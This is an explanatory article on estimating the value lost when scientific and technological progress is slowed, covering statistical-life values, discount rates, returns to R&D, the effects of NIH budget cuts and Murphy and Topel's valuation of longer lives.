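# Estimating the value lost when scientific and technological progress is slowed

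## How a slowdown in progress is turned into a figure

Scientific and technological progress lengthens lives, raises incomes and gives people new goods. Anything that slows it, such as a cut in research budgets, a stricter approval process or a ban on a field of study, reduces these benefits. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate this loss so that governments can compare it with the benefits of slowing down. The comparison matters most where the research itself is dangerous. For example, if a government could avert an engineered pandemic by slowing biological research for ten years, it would need to know how much would be lost and in what units to measure the loss.

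Estimates usually measure the loss in deaths, years of life or money. Deaths are the easiest to grasp, but counting them gives a child and a ninety-year-old equal weight and omits every benefit of research besides keeping people alive. Counting years of life gives the child's death more weight. Only money can also cover benefits such as a cheaper lamp or a faster computer, which is why economists tend to prefer it.

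In any of these units, the loss is the difference between what happens under the restriction and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. If a ban stops one laboratory and a competitor abroad makes the same discovery six months later than the laboratory would have, the loss is six months of the discovery's benefits, not the discovery itself.

### The price of a small risk

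The usual money figure for a death is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That cut would prevent one death in the group on average, and the group would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, for it. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

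Researchers get the equivalent of the $100 mostly from wages. If workers in a dangerous trade face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safe jobs, they are trading risk for money at $10 million per death. Higher prices for safer cars provide similar evidence, as do surveys that ask people directly. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who developed the modern calculation, told Merrefield in *Q&A* that until 1980 American agencies used a "cost of death" of a few hundred thousand dollars. This was essentially the victim's lost earnings, so a pensioner's death counted for almost nothing. Early in the Reagan administration, the White House budget office rejected a rule on hazardous chemicals at work because its costs exceeded its benefits. Viscusi redid the analysis with his own value of three to four million dollars, which multiplied the benefits by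 ten, and the White House approved the rule the day after receiving it.

Current American figures are higher. EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) recommend $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025. Both figures are less precise than they look. EPA's is the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates ranging from $1.3 million to $30 million, all from studies published between 1974 and 1991, and the agency acknowledges that they may reflect outdated preferences. A "$3 trillion" loss calculated from such a value could be several times larger or smaller for the same number of deaths.

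The practice also has political opponents. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that in January 2026 EPA decided to stop calculating the money value of health gains when it sets air pollution limits. Viscusi objected that this amounts to valuing lives at zero. The same can happen with research, where a benefit that analysts don't price can easily drop out of a comparison with costs that have prices.

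Health services more often use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as less. NICE, which assesses medicines for England's health service, gets these weights from a short questionnaire. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and a formula based on the general public's judgments turns the answers into a number. If a drug raises that number from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, the patient gains two quality-adjusted life years, even without living longer. Since 2026 NICE has used a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained.

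### Benefits that lie in the future

Research pays off late, so estimates of its value depend heavily on how much a future benefit counts today. Analysts convert future benefits with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark them down. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. At 3 per cent, £100 of benefit in 20 years is worth about £55 today.

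HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains the British government's earlier discount rate as the sum of 0.5 per cent for impatience, 1 per cent for catastrophes that might upset any plan (with extinction as the extreme case) and 2 per cent because people will probably be richer later and so gain less from an extra pound. For effects on health and life, the Treasury dropped the last part, leaving 1.5 per cent, on the ground that another year of life does not become less welcome as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended a general rate of 3 per cent, which the government adopted as its headline rate that autumn, according to the University of York (2026). Freeman and Groom also recommended abolishing the separate rate for health. They would instead put a money value on health, increase that value by about 2 per cent a year and discount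 it like everything else, which gives nearly the same answer.

The White House budget office lowered its default discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent in 2023, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported, but later rescinded the new guidance, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It uses 7 per cent to account for regulatory costs under a 2025 executive order, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains. These differences hardly matter over a few years, but over the decades that research takes to produce benefits, they can affect the estimate more than any fact about the research.

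### Late, slower or never

A slowdown can delay a benefit, keep a growth rate lower, or prevent a discovery altogether.

For the simplest case, take a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year and arrives three years late. If nothing else fills the gap, the delay costs 300,000 deaths. The damage then stops, because from the fourth year on patients get the same treatment that they would have had anyway. Suppose further that each of the dead would have lived ten more years in full health. The same loss then takes the following forms:

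| Measure | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100,000 × 3 | 300,000 |
| Quality-adjusted life years | 300,000 × 10 | 3 million |
| Money, at the value of a statistical life | 300,000 × $10 million | $3 trillion |
| Money, at a value per year of life | 3 million × $250,000 | $750 billion |
| Money, at NICE's threshold | 3 million × £25,000 to £35,000 | £75 billion to £105 billion |

The $250,000 figure is $10 million divided by 40, roughly the number of years a middle-aged worker has left. EPA describes this method but does not recommend it, because it assumes that every year of life has the same value, and some studies contradict that. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they may value each one more. NICE's threshold gives the lowest figure because it limits what a tax-funded service will pay for a year of health, whereas the value of a statistical life measures what people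 would give up for their own safety. The highest money figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even though both assume the same deaths.

The result also depends on timing. If the treatment was 20 years away even without the slowdown, so that the extra deaths occur in years 20 to 22, the $3 trillion falls to about $2.2 trillion at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, $1.6 trillion at 3 per cent and $0.7 trillion at 7 per cent.

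Suppose that research raises income by 1 per cent a year, and that all research halts for one year and then resumes at its old pace without catching up. Income is then 1 per cent lower than it would have been, in that year and in every later one. If research is the only source of growth, the present value of these losses is 0.01 / (r − 0.01) of one year's income, where r is the discount rate. That is half a year's income at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a full year's at 2 per cent and a sixth of a year's at 7 per cent.

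Now suppose that research continues but its contribution to growth falls by half, to 0.5 per cent a year, for fifty years. Income at the end is (1.005 / 1.01)^50, or about 0.78, times what it would otherwise have been. It is 22 per cent lower, and has only reached the level it would otherwise have reached after 25 years. This gap remains even if growth then recovers fully, so a modest slowdown that persists can reduce income far more than a complete halt that ends on schedule.

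When a discovery is never made, the loss continues until something replaces it. If the treatment in the first example never arrives and nothing replaces it, 100,000 people die each year indefinitely, and the present value of the loss is about $33 trillion at a 3 per cent discount rate, compared with less than $3 trillion for the three-year delay. In practice something would probably replace it eventually, so the estimate depends on a guess about when. Such losses are also the hardest to see, because statisticians can count the patients who died while a known drug awaited approval but cannot list the drugs that nobody invented.

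The loss from a cut also depends on which research it removes. The average return is the return on all research, while the marginal return is the return on the last part funded, which the cut would remove. If funders choose the most promising projects first, a 10 per cent cut should lose less than 10 per cent of the benefits. Murphy and Topel (2005) reason at the margin in *The Value of Health and Longevity*. They estimate that a permanent 1 per cent fall in American cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion, so an additional $100 billion for cancer research and treatment would be worthwhile even if it had only a one-in-five chance of achieving that fall and otherwise achieved nothing. This calculation does not depend on the return on past cancer research. A ban on a whole field, by contrast, removes the best projects along with the worst, so the average return in that field is the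 better guide.

### Objections to pricing life

Many people object that the value of a statistical life rises with income. Richer people pay more for the same cut in risk, so applying the value strictly across countries would make a late malaria vaccine a smaller loss than a late heart drug for Americans, even if the malaria delay killed more people. Within the United States, the EPA avoids this problem by using one value for everyone, whatever their income or age, and raising it as the country grows richer. Economists also reply that the value is based on what people would choose for themselves, since a poor family that had to buy safety at the American price would go without food or schooling that it wants more.

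That reply works when the family keeps the money, but it is much weaker when somebody else imposes the risk. Waisman (2026) points out in *At Risk with No Benefit* that people who breathe a factory's fumes often gain nothing from the factory. Similarly, the workers in the wage studies received extra pay for their danger, but a child who dies because a vaccine came late received nothing, and neither did the child's parents. For losses spread across the world, deaths or quality-adjusted life years are fairer measures than money values that vary with income.

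Another objection is that what people will pay to avoid small risks may not scale up to large ones. People who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 cannot pay $10 million to escape certain death, because they do not have it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that a value of $10 million per life implies that each American would pay $100,000 to avoid even a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's income per head. EPA applies its figure to risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. The late treatment falls inside that range if all 100,000 lives are American, since it changes the average American's yearly risk by roughly 1 in 3,400, but a catastrophe that might kill a tenth of humanity falls far outside it. For very large or very long projects, Freeman and Groom also advise against relying on standard discount rates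 and ask analysts to model people's welfare directly.

### Why anyone would accept such losses

The argument for accepting losses from slower progress uses the same kind of calculation. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. In Jones's model, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year to reduce that risk is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. Losing income through slower research would be justified on the same terms if the slowdown lowered the risk, but that assumption is often the weakest part of the argument.

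Some proposals go beyond a pause to a suppression regime, a lasting arrangement under which governments, an international body or a superintelligent AI would stop research or technology they judged too dangerous. Such a regime has no planned end, so some of the discoveries it blocks would never be made, and the value lost can't be estimated well from the value lost in a three-year delay.

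## What American research spending returns and what a large cut would lose

Economists have estimated the average value of research by considering the most extreme slowdown, a halt to all of it. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates the social return on American research and development, which is its benefit to everyone compared with its cost. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from the Charles Jones who studies AI risk.) Many earlier studies followed a single successful technology, such as hybrid corn, and so left out the failures. An estimate for the whole economy includes the cost of failed and duplicated projects, as well as benefits to imitators, customers and later inventors that nobody could trace individually.

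### A year without research

If research causes all growth in income per person, a one-year halt leaves income permanently lower by one year's growth, g, even if the country then carries out all the same projects, each a year late. At a discount rate of r, that loss has a present value of g / r of one year's income. In exchange, the country saves a year's research spending, which is x / y of its income, where x is research spending and y is income. Dividing the loss by the saving gives the return on research:

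return = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

American income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year in the long run, and research by companies, universities and government has cost about 2.7 per cent of national income. Jones and Summers use a discount rate of 5 per cent. Dividing the growth rate by the discount rate gives 0.36, and dividing that by research's share of income, 0.027, gives a return of 13.3. On average, a dollar of research produces about $13 of benefits in today's money. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, a one-year halt to research would save about $0.8 trillion in spending and lose about $11 trillion in benefits.

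The return rises to $67 per dollar at a discount rate of 1 per cent and falls to $9.50 at 7 per cent. Benefits would equal costs only at a discount rate of 67 per cent, a measure of the return that is easier to compare with other investments.

The simple version treats the yearly loss as a fixed sum. If the loss grows with the economy, its present value is 1.8 / (5 − 1.8), or 56 per cent of a year's income instead of 36 per cent. The return stays at 13.3 because research spending also grows with income and the halt postpones every later year's spending, so the saving rises in the same proportion as the loss. Jones and Summers get the same ratio if research stops permanently.

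### What raises and lowers the estimate

The starting figure assumes that research pays off immediately. Companies usually bring a product to market one to five years after the research, and academic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity in the industries that use it. Most American research spending goes to developing particular products, so Jones and Summers put the average delay at about six and a half years, which reduces the return to $9.60. If all research took 20 years to pay off, the return would still be $4.90.

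Capital investment makes a larger difference. A better microprocessor is useful only once someone has built it into machines and companies have bought them. If growth requires this investment as well as research, the cost of growth may be as much as 9 per cent of income instead of 2.7 per cent, and the return on each dollar falls to $4. This correction matters when a government is deciding how much to invest, but it matters less for estimating what a halt would lose. The estimated loss of income stays the same, but the saving is larger because companies would also stop buying the machines that new inventions would have required.

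Other corrections raise the estimated return. Official statistics probably overstate inflation and therefore understate growth, partly because they account poorly for new and improved products. They also leave out most of the value of longer lives. And the United States, which spends a larger share of its income on research than most rich countries, has grown more slowly than rich countries as a whole since 2000.

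| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive 6.5 years late | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive 20 years late | $4.90 |
| Growth also requires companies' net investment | $5.30 |
| Growth also requires all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.00 |
| True growth is 0.65 percentage points higher than measured | $18.10 |
| Better health counts as income | $15.80 to $31.90 |
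| All OECD countries together | $31.80 |
| All OECD countries, with all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.80 |

Jones and Summers conclude that it is difficult to find an average return below $4 per dollar, and that adjusting for health, inflation or foreign benefits can raise it above $20. The high end is less well supported than the low end, since they describe the health adjustment as especially speculative. But the return could also be lower than $4. If half of all growth would occur without any research or investment, a case they consider, $4 becomes $2, and a 7 per cent discount rate then lowers it to about $1.40. Research would still pay for itself, but a person who feared a catastrophe could give up the net gain much more readily than at $13.

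### Does growth come from research spending?

All of these figures rest on the assumption that income per person would stop growing without research or the investment that accompanies it. That is the usual view in growth theory, in which each additional machine of the same kind raises output by less. However, some improvements seem to require no spending. In a well-known case, productivity at a Swedish ironworks in Horndal kept rising without any formal investment, apparently because the workers got better at their jobs. American growth also depends on foreign research. If only the United States stopped doing research, its companies could still adopt inventions from elsewhere, so Americans would lose less than the formula implies. Foreigners who use American inventions would also lose something.

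Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, finds the thought experiment compelling but wants to check it against data, and notes that it cannot separate public from private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, provide such a check for federal spending. Productivity may rise after a budget increase for other reasons, because Congress may raise research budgets in a recession or when a field looks promising. To address this, Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the postwar budgets of the five main research agencies. They found 218 large changes, by Clancy's count, and read documents from the time to learn the reason for each. They excluded changes that responded to the economy and kept those with other causes, such as the space race with the Soviet Union. They then tracked American productivity for 15 years after each change.

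Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the effect of government research capital, which is past research spending minus an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. When a change in nondefence budgets raised this capital by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent, mostly after 8 to 15 years. Part of that rise came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the same period. After removing that part, they estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent a year, so an extra dollar of nondefence research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to yearly output until it becomes obsolete. They attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth to this research. They found no clear effect from defence research, perhaps because much of it is secret and most of it goes into developing weapons.

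These returns are two to three times the 67 per cent that Jones and Summers calculated for all research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, show that both results can be true. An earlier study put the return on private research at 55 per cent. If that is right and the overall average is 67 per cent, government research as a whole, which makes up a little under half of the total, must return about 81 per cent. If nondefence research returns 171 per cent, their preferred figure, defence research must then return just under 10 per cent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they treat each type of research's share of the total as constant, although these shares have changed a great deal since 1947.

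The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers one country over about 70 years. Congress may also have put money into fields that were about to succeed anyway. Clancy gives the example of Sputnik, which showed Americans that they were behind in space but also that satellites were possible. Dyèvre (2024) used a different method, matching individual companies to the government research closest to their own patents. According to Clancy, a 1 per cent increase in that research raised a company's productivity by about 0.024 per cent within five years. Since American income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a 1.3 per cent increase in the growth rate, slightly more than the 1 per cent expected if growth rose in proportion to research. Clancy warns against taking the comparison too seriously, but two methods with different weaknesses both suggest that public research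 has a large effect on growth. Neither supports the claim that growth would stop without research.

### Ideas that are harder to find

Past returns may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth that each one produces. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in progress per researcher for crop yields and for treatments of cancer and heart disease.

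This does not reduce the average return in the Jones–Summers formula, because both the growth rate and the share of income spent on research have been fairly steady. A constant share of a growing economy pays for more researchers every year, and the extra researchers have roughly made up for the harder problems. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow, and the formula would overstate the value of later research.

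Harder ideas also make a temporary halt less costly. Jones and Summers write the more general relationship as

growth = δ × A^(θ − 1) × L^σ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent θ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain requires more research than the last. A country that has paused for a year is then working on slightly easier problems than it otherwise would be. If it resumes with as many researchers as it would have had without the pause, it gradually catches up. With θ at zero and growth at 1.8 per cent, half of the gap closes in a little under 40 years, and the present value of the loss falls from 56 to 36 per cent of a year's income. Lost progress is partly recoverable in this model, though most people alive at the time of the pause would see only some of the recovery.

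The other exponent, σ, matters more for an ordinary budget cut. It describes how much additional researchers add when they all work at the same time. If they mostly duplicate each other's work, σ is low and a cut loses little. Economists don't know either exponent well, but the two together must be consistent with past growth, which limits the possible combinations. Within those limits, Jones and Summers find that an additional dollar of research returns between $3.70 and $11.40, compared with the average return of $13.30. At $3.70, doubling research would increase the output of new ideas by only 17 per cent.

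*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. It finds that American companies get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a company's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady for four decades. The decline has been in the part of companies' growth that patents do not explain. On this evidence, the fall in growth per researcher since the 1980s reveals little about research itself, and a cut today would lose about as much as a similar cut would have lost then. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Bloom and colleagues define ideas by the growth they produce and remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Patents are also an imperfect measure of what research produces, because they differ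 enormously in value and a company can file more of them without inventing more.

### The research that a cut would remove

People have doubted the value of the last dollar spent on research for as long as the American government has funded research on a large scale. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most public medical research, had a budget of $3.4 million in 1946 and $959 million in 1965. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes an official review in 1955 in which reviewers already asked whether the agency had outgrown the supply of worthwhile projects. In 1963 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had made the case for public science after the war, told Congress that a country that spent enough on research would end up supporting "the trivial and mediocre".

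Jones and Summers give two reasons to expect marginal projects to be better than Bush feared. First, companies choose projects by the profit they expect for themselves, while most of the social return goes to other people. If those outside benefits are unrelated to profit, a project that a company barely decides to fund will benefit others about as much as the project it expects to profit from most. Second, nobody is very good at predicting success. The partners of one prominent venture capital firm scored start-ups before investing in them, and their scores had almost no relation to later returns. If funders can't tell the best projects from the rest, the last ones they fund will be about as good as the average.

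Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, estimated how additional NIH funding affects patenting by private companies. Expert panels score applications to the NIH, and each of its institutes funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. In a given year, one area of research may by chance have several applications just above the cutoff while a similar area has several just below it. Azoulay and colleagues compared such areas, whose funding differed for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. The estimate accounts for research that companies may have cut when public money arrived, but it counts patents, most of which never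 become a medicine.

In September 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat published a study in *Science* of what would have happened to new drugs if the NIH had been 40 per cent smaller. As the abstract in Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* explains, they took the agency's grants from 1980 to 2007 and identified the 40 per cent with the lowest scores, which a smaller agency would not have funded. They called these grants "at-risk" and looked for traces of them in the patents of 557 drugs that American regulators approved from 2000 to 2023. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

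| Link between drug and NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded publication | 331 | 59% |
| A patent cites at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| A patent directly acknowledges an NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |

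The drugs linked to at-risk grants include the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may*. Of the 40 drugs with a direct grant acknowledgement, 14 (35 per cent) had one to an at-risk grant. Such acknowledgements would be rare if low-scored grants had been much less useful than the rest. The numbers are small, and a patent can acknowledge several grants, but they fit the argument that reviewers can't reliably identify the research that will matter.

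None of these links proves that the drug would have been lost. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* quotes the study's warning that a citation does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". Inventors cite papers for many reasons, including background and rival approaches. Another laboratory might have made the same finding a year later, or a company or charity might have paid for the work. In those cases patients would have lost the drug for a few years at most. The threshold of a quarter of citations is a reasonable way to look for the drugs that depended most on at-risk research, but it can miss a drug that depended on one paper out of fifty and include a drug whose inventors cited twenty papers they never needed.

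The study probably also misses some losses. It covers only small-molecule drugs, the kind that usually come as pills, and leaves out vaccines, gene therapies, diagnostic tests and surgery. It also leaves out research that led to a drug only through other research. And it doesn't count the scientists who would have left the field, or never entered it, if there had been less money for training.

A much larger figure, often cited in debates about the NIH, shows why the definition matters. In *Written Testimony* to the House of Representatives, Ginexi (2026) stated that NIH-supported work contributed to 354 of 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, and that cutting the funding "does not slow the pipeline. It ends it." The figure counts any earlier NIH-funded research behind a drug, however distant. It does not show that a partial cut would end the pipeline, because a drug that draws on hundreds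 of earlier studies may need only some of them.

Evidence from past cuts suggests that other funders replace some of the lost money but pay for different work. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a study of sudden federal funding cuts at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. Researchers in the affected fields published less and founded fewer high-technology companies. They took out more patents, but other inventors cited those patents less often, as private funders with different aims provided more of the money.

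### From a budget cut to $8 trillion

The best-known estimate of what a large cut would lose appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2025. Cutler and Glaeser, in *Cutting the NIH*, considered a proposal by the Trump administration to reduce the agency's budget by 43 per cent, or $20 billion a year. They looked only at new drugs and treatments and reasoned as follows:

1. The agency would save some money through greater efficiency, so a cut of about 40 per cent would reduce actual research by 33 per cent.
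2. By the estimates of Azoulay and colleagues, a 33 per cent cut leads to 15.3 per cent fewer drug patents, and therefore to 15.3 per cent fewer new treatments.
3. American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015, and new treatments accounted for 48 per cent of the increase, or about 1.6 years. If the next 25 years would otherwise be similar, 15.3 per cent fewer treatments means a loss of 0.24 years per person.
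4. For 340 million Americans, that comes to 82 million years of life. At $100,000 a year, the loss is $8.2 trillion.

Over the same 25 years the government would save $500 billion, so the loss is 16 times the saving. This ratio is close to the upper part of the range that Jones and Summers found for research in general, although Cutler and Glaeser used a completely different method.

The second step is the weakest. Azoulay and colleagues observed small windfalls around the funding cutoff, but Cutler and Glaeser apply the result to the loss of a third of all research. A cut that large could do less damage per dollar if other funders stepped in, or more if laboratories closed and their staff left science. The assumption that treatments fall in proportion to patents is also uncertain. If companies dropped mainly their least promising patents, they would lose less than 15.3 per cent of useful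 drugs.

The estimate also has the losses arriving too soon. Academic research typically takes about 20 years to affect an industry, so most of the treatments that a cut in 2026 would prevent would not have arrived until the 2040s. Some of the 340 million people in the calculation will have died by then. Cutler and Glaeser also do not discount future losses or savings. If the whole loss came in the twenty-fifth year, its present value at a 3 per cent discount rate would be $3.9 trillion, compared with about $350 billion for the savings, and the ratio of losses to savings would fall from 16 to 11. At 7 per cent, the ratio would be between 6 and 7.

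Other choices make the estimate too low. Cutler and Glaeser value a year of life at $100,000, the bottom of the range they cite, and using the top would double the loss to $16.4 trillion. They also leave out people in other countries, Americans not yet born and health improvements that do not lengthen life. Even a quarter of their estimate would be a loss of about $2 trillion, four times the undiscounted saving. The conclusion that the loss exceeds the saving is therefore much more certain than the size of the loss. Both economists work at Harvard, which receives NIH money, and Cutler holds NIH grants, but they show every step of the calculation, so readers can substitute their own numbers.

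The same article reports that each dollar of NIH spending produces $2.56 of economic activity, and Ginexi gives a similar figure of $2.46. These figures measure the wages and orders that follow when a laboratory spends its grant, which government spending on a road would also generate. They leave out the value of what the laboratory discovers, so they should not be added to the $8.2 trillion or compared with the returns that Jones and Summers calculated.

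### What happened to American research budgets in 2025 and 2026

Congress kept the NIH budget roughly level rather than adopting the cut that Cutler and Glaeser analysed. The administration had proposed reducing the budget from roughly $48 billion in 2025 to about $27 billion in 2026 and closing entire institutes, according to *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), a report from the technology policy institute ITIF.

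The administration had also reportedly cancelled more than 2,100 NIH grants, worth about $9.5 billion, by May 2025. *Robust NIH Funding Saves Lives, Strengthens America*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, calculates that NIH awarded almost $5 billion less in research grants in the twelve months to June 2025 than in the previous twelve. The agency then had to commit the rest of its money very quickly, because any money still uncommitted at the end of September would return to the Treasury.

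Research awards were still slow in 2026, even though Congress had provided the money. AAU, an association of research universities, reported that the NIH was inviting fewer applications, partly because political appointees at the agency, the health department and the White House budget office now had to approve each invitation. An NIH official told *Nature* that fewer invitations could widen gaps in knowledge about rare and neglected diseases.

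A permanent loss of $5 billion in NIH grants would mean roughly 1,350 fewer private patents, based on Azoulay and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 patents for every $10 million. If the NIH awarded the money a few months late, most of those patents would probably still appear, slightly later. Cancelled grants are harder to make up for, since a laboratory that has dismissed its staff or ended a clinical trial halfway cannot simply resume when the money returns.

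## The fall in American death rates after 1970

National income leaves out most of the value of longer lives, so any return on research calculated from income growth leaves it out too. Murphy and Topel tried to estimate that value for the United States, where life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. Until 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among babies and children. After 1970 it came mainly from fewer deaths among older adults, especially deaths from heart disease.

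### What another year is worth

Murphy and Topel begin with what a person gets from one more year alive. The year brings income and free time, and people usually value what they consume at more than it costs them. The value of a year of life is therefore

v = y + c × Φ

where y is income and c is consumption, both including free time priced at the person's wage. Φ is the consumer surplus on each dollar of consumption, meaning what it is worth to the person beyond its cost. Take a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 a year at $30 an hour and has as many hours of free time as of work. His income and consumption, counted this way, are both $120,000. Murphy and Topel set Φ at about 2.1 for his age, so the year is worth about $373,000 to him.

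Nobody can observe Φ directly. It depends on how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, and on how poor they would have to be before life was no longer worth living. Under other assumptions that Murphy and Topel consider, the same man's year would be worth from $169,000 to $731,000. They chose values that agree with the wage studies, so that the average value of a statistical life between the ages of 25 and 55 comes to $6.3 million, the figure EPA used at the time. A reader who prefers a different figure can scale the gains in proportion.

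In the model a year is worth most at around 50 and less than half as much by 80, because people consume less as their health declines. The amount that a person of age a would pay for a medical advance is then

V(a) = ∫ v(t) × S(t, a) × Γ(t, a) dt

The integral sums over all later ages t. S(t, a) is the chance of surviving from age a to age t, discounted because that year lies in the future, and Γ(t, a) is the proportional increase in that chance from the advance. Each future year therefore counts for its value multiplied by the discounted increase in the person's chance of reaching it. A second term covers advances that improve health without lengthening life, but Murphy and Topel leave it out of their main results because they could not measure such improvements directly.

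To get the value to the whole country, they add up everyone now alive and everyone still to be born:

W = Σ N(a) × V(a) + N_f × V(0)

N(a) is the number of people of age a, and N_f is the number of future births, discounted at 3.5 per cent a year. An advance is therefore worth more in a large, rich country, and most when many people are a little younger than the age when the disease usually begins.

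### Gains of half of GDP

By this method, the fall in death rates since 1900 was worth more than $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000. A 30-year-old man in 2000 could expect 11.3 more years of life than a man of the same age in 1900, which the model values at about $1 million. This means he would be roughly indifferent to an offer of $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900 while keeping his modern income. The value is far below 11 times $373,000 because the extra years are decades away and come mostly in old age, when the model gives each year a lower value.

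The fall in death rates from 1970 to 2000 was worth $95 trillion. About two-thirds of that value went to people alive in 2000 and the rest to later generations. Dividing the total by 30 gives the best-known figure, $3.2 trillion a year, or about half of average GDP over the period. Fewer deaths from heart disease account for about half of this, or $1.5 trillion a year. Men gained almost twice as much as women, whose progress slowed after 1980.

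The comparison with GDP somewhat overstates the gains because it values them all at what Americans in 2000 would have paid, and Americans in 2000 were richer and more numerous than those of the 1970s. Murphy and Topel also value each decade's gains using that decade's incomes and population. By this measure, the gains equal about half of GDP in the 1970s, about a quarter in the 1980s and 1990s, and about a third over the whole period.

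In *The Health of Nations* (2003), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether people would rather keep the improvement in health since 1950 or the improvement in everything else they consume. Murphy and Topel cite his estimate that the two were worth about the same, and their own figures are similar. If income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year, each year's growth has a present value of 0.018 / 0.035, or about half a year's income, at their discount rate of 3.5 per cent. The yearly gain in health was worth between a third and a half of a year's income. An estimate of lost growth that leaves out health could therefore miss almost half of the value lost in a general slowdown, provided that research contributes as much to health as it does to income.

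### Why progress against one disease raises the value of the next

Curing cancer is worth little to someone who is certain to die of a heart attack first. In the equation for V(a), progress against heart disease raises S(t, a) at older ages, and S multiplies the value of every other advance. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in death rates from 1970 to 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18 per cent, partly because people were more likely to live long enough to benefit and partly because more people were still alive. The increase is 22 per cent for progress against heart disease but only 8 per cent for progress against car accidents, which often kill people too young to have been at much risk of heart disease.

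Better heart treatment may help explain why cancer death rates seemed to improve so little. The overall age-adjusted rate stayed fairly constant because deaths fell among younger people and rose among older ones. Murphy and Topel suggest that people who survived because of better heart treatment may have been more prone to die of cancer later.

The loss from restricting research in one field depends on whether progress continues in others. A ban on cancer research would cause a greater loss in a country that kept reducing heart disease than in one that had stopped. Adding up separate estimates of the loss from each ban, each assuming that all other research continued, would overstate the loss from banning all research.

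### What remains after medical spending

Americans also spent much more on medical care, which rose from 11.3 per cent of consumption in 1970 to 19.6 per cent in 2000. Murphy and Topel subtracted the present value of this higher spending from the gains, assuming that it would continue for current and future generations.

| Trillions of 2004 dollars | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 1970–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
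| Value of longer lives | 47.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 95.3 |
| Increase in medical spending | 8.2 | 14.9 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| Net gain | 39.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 |

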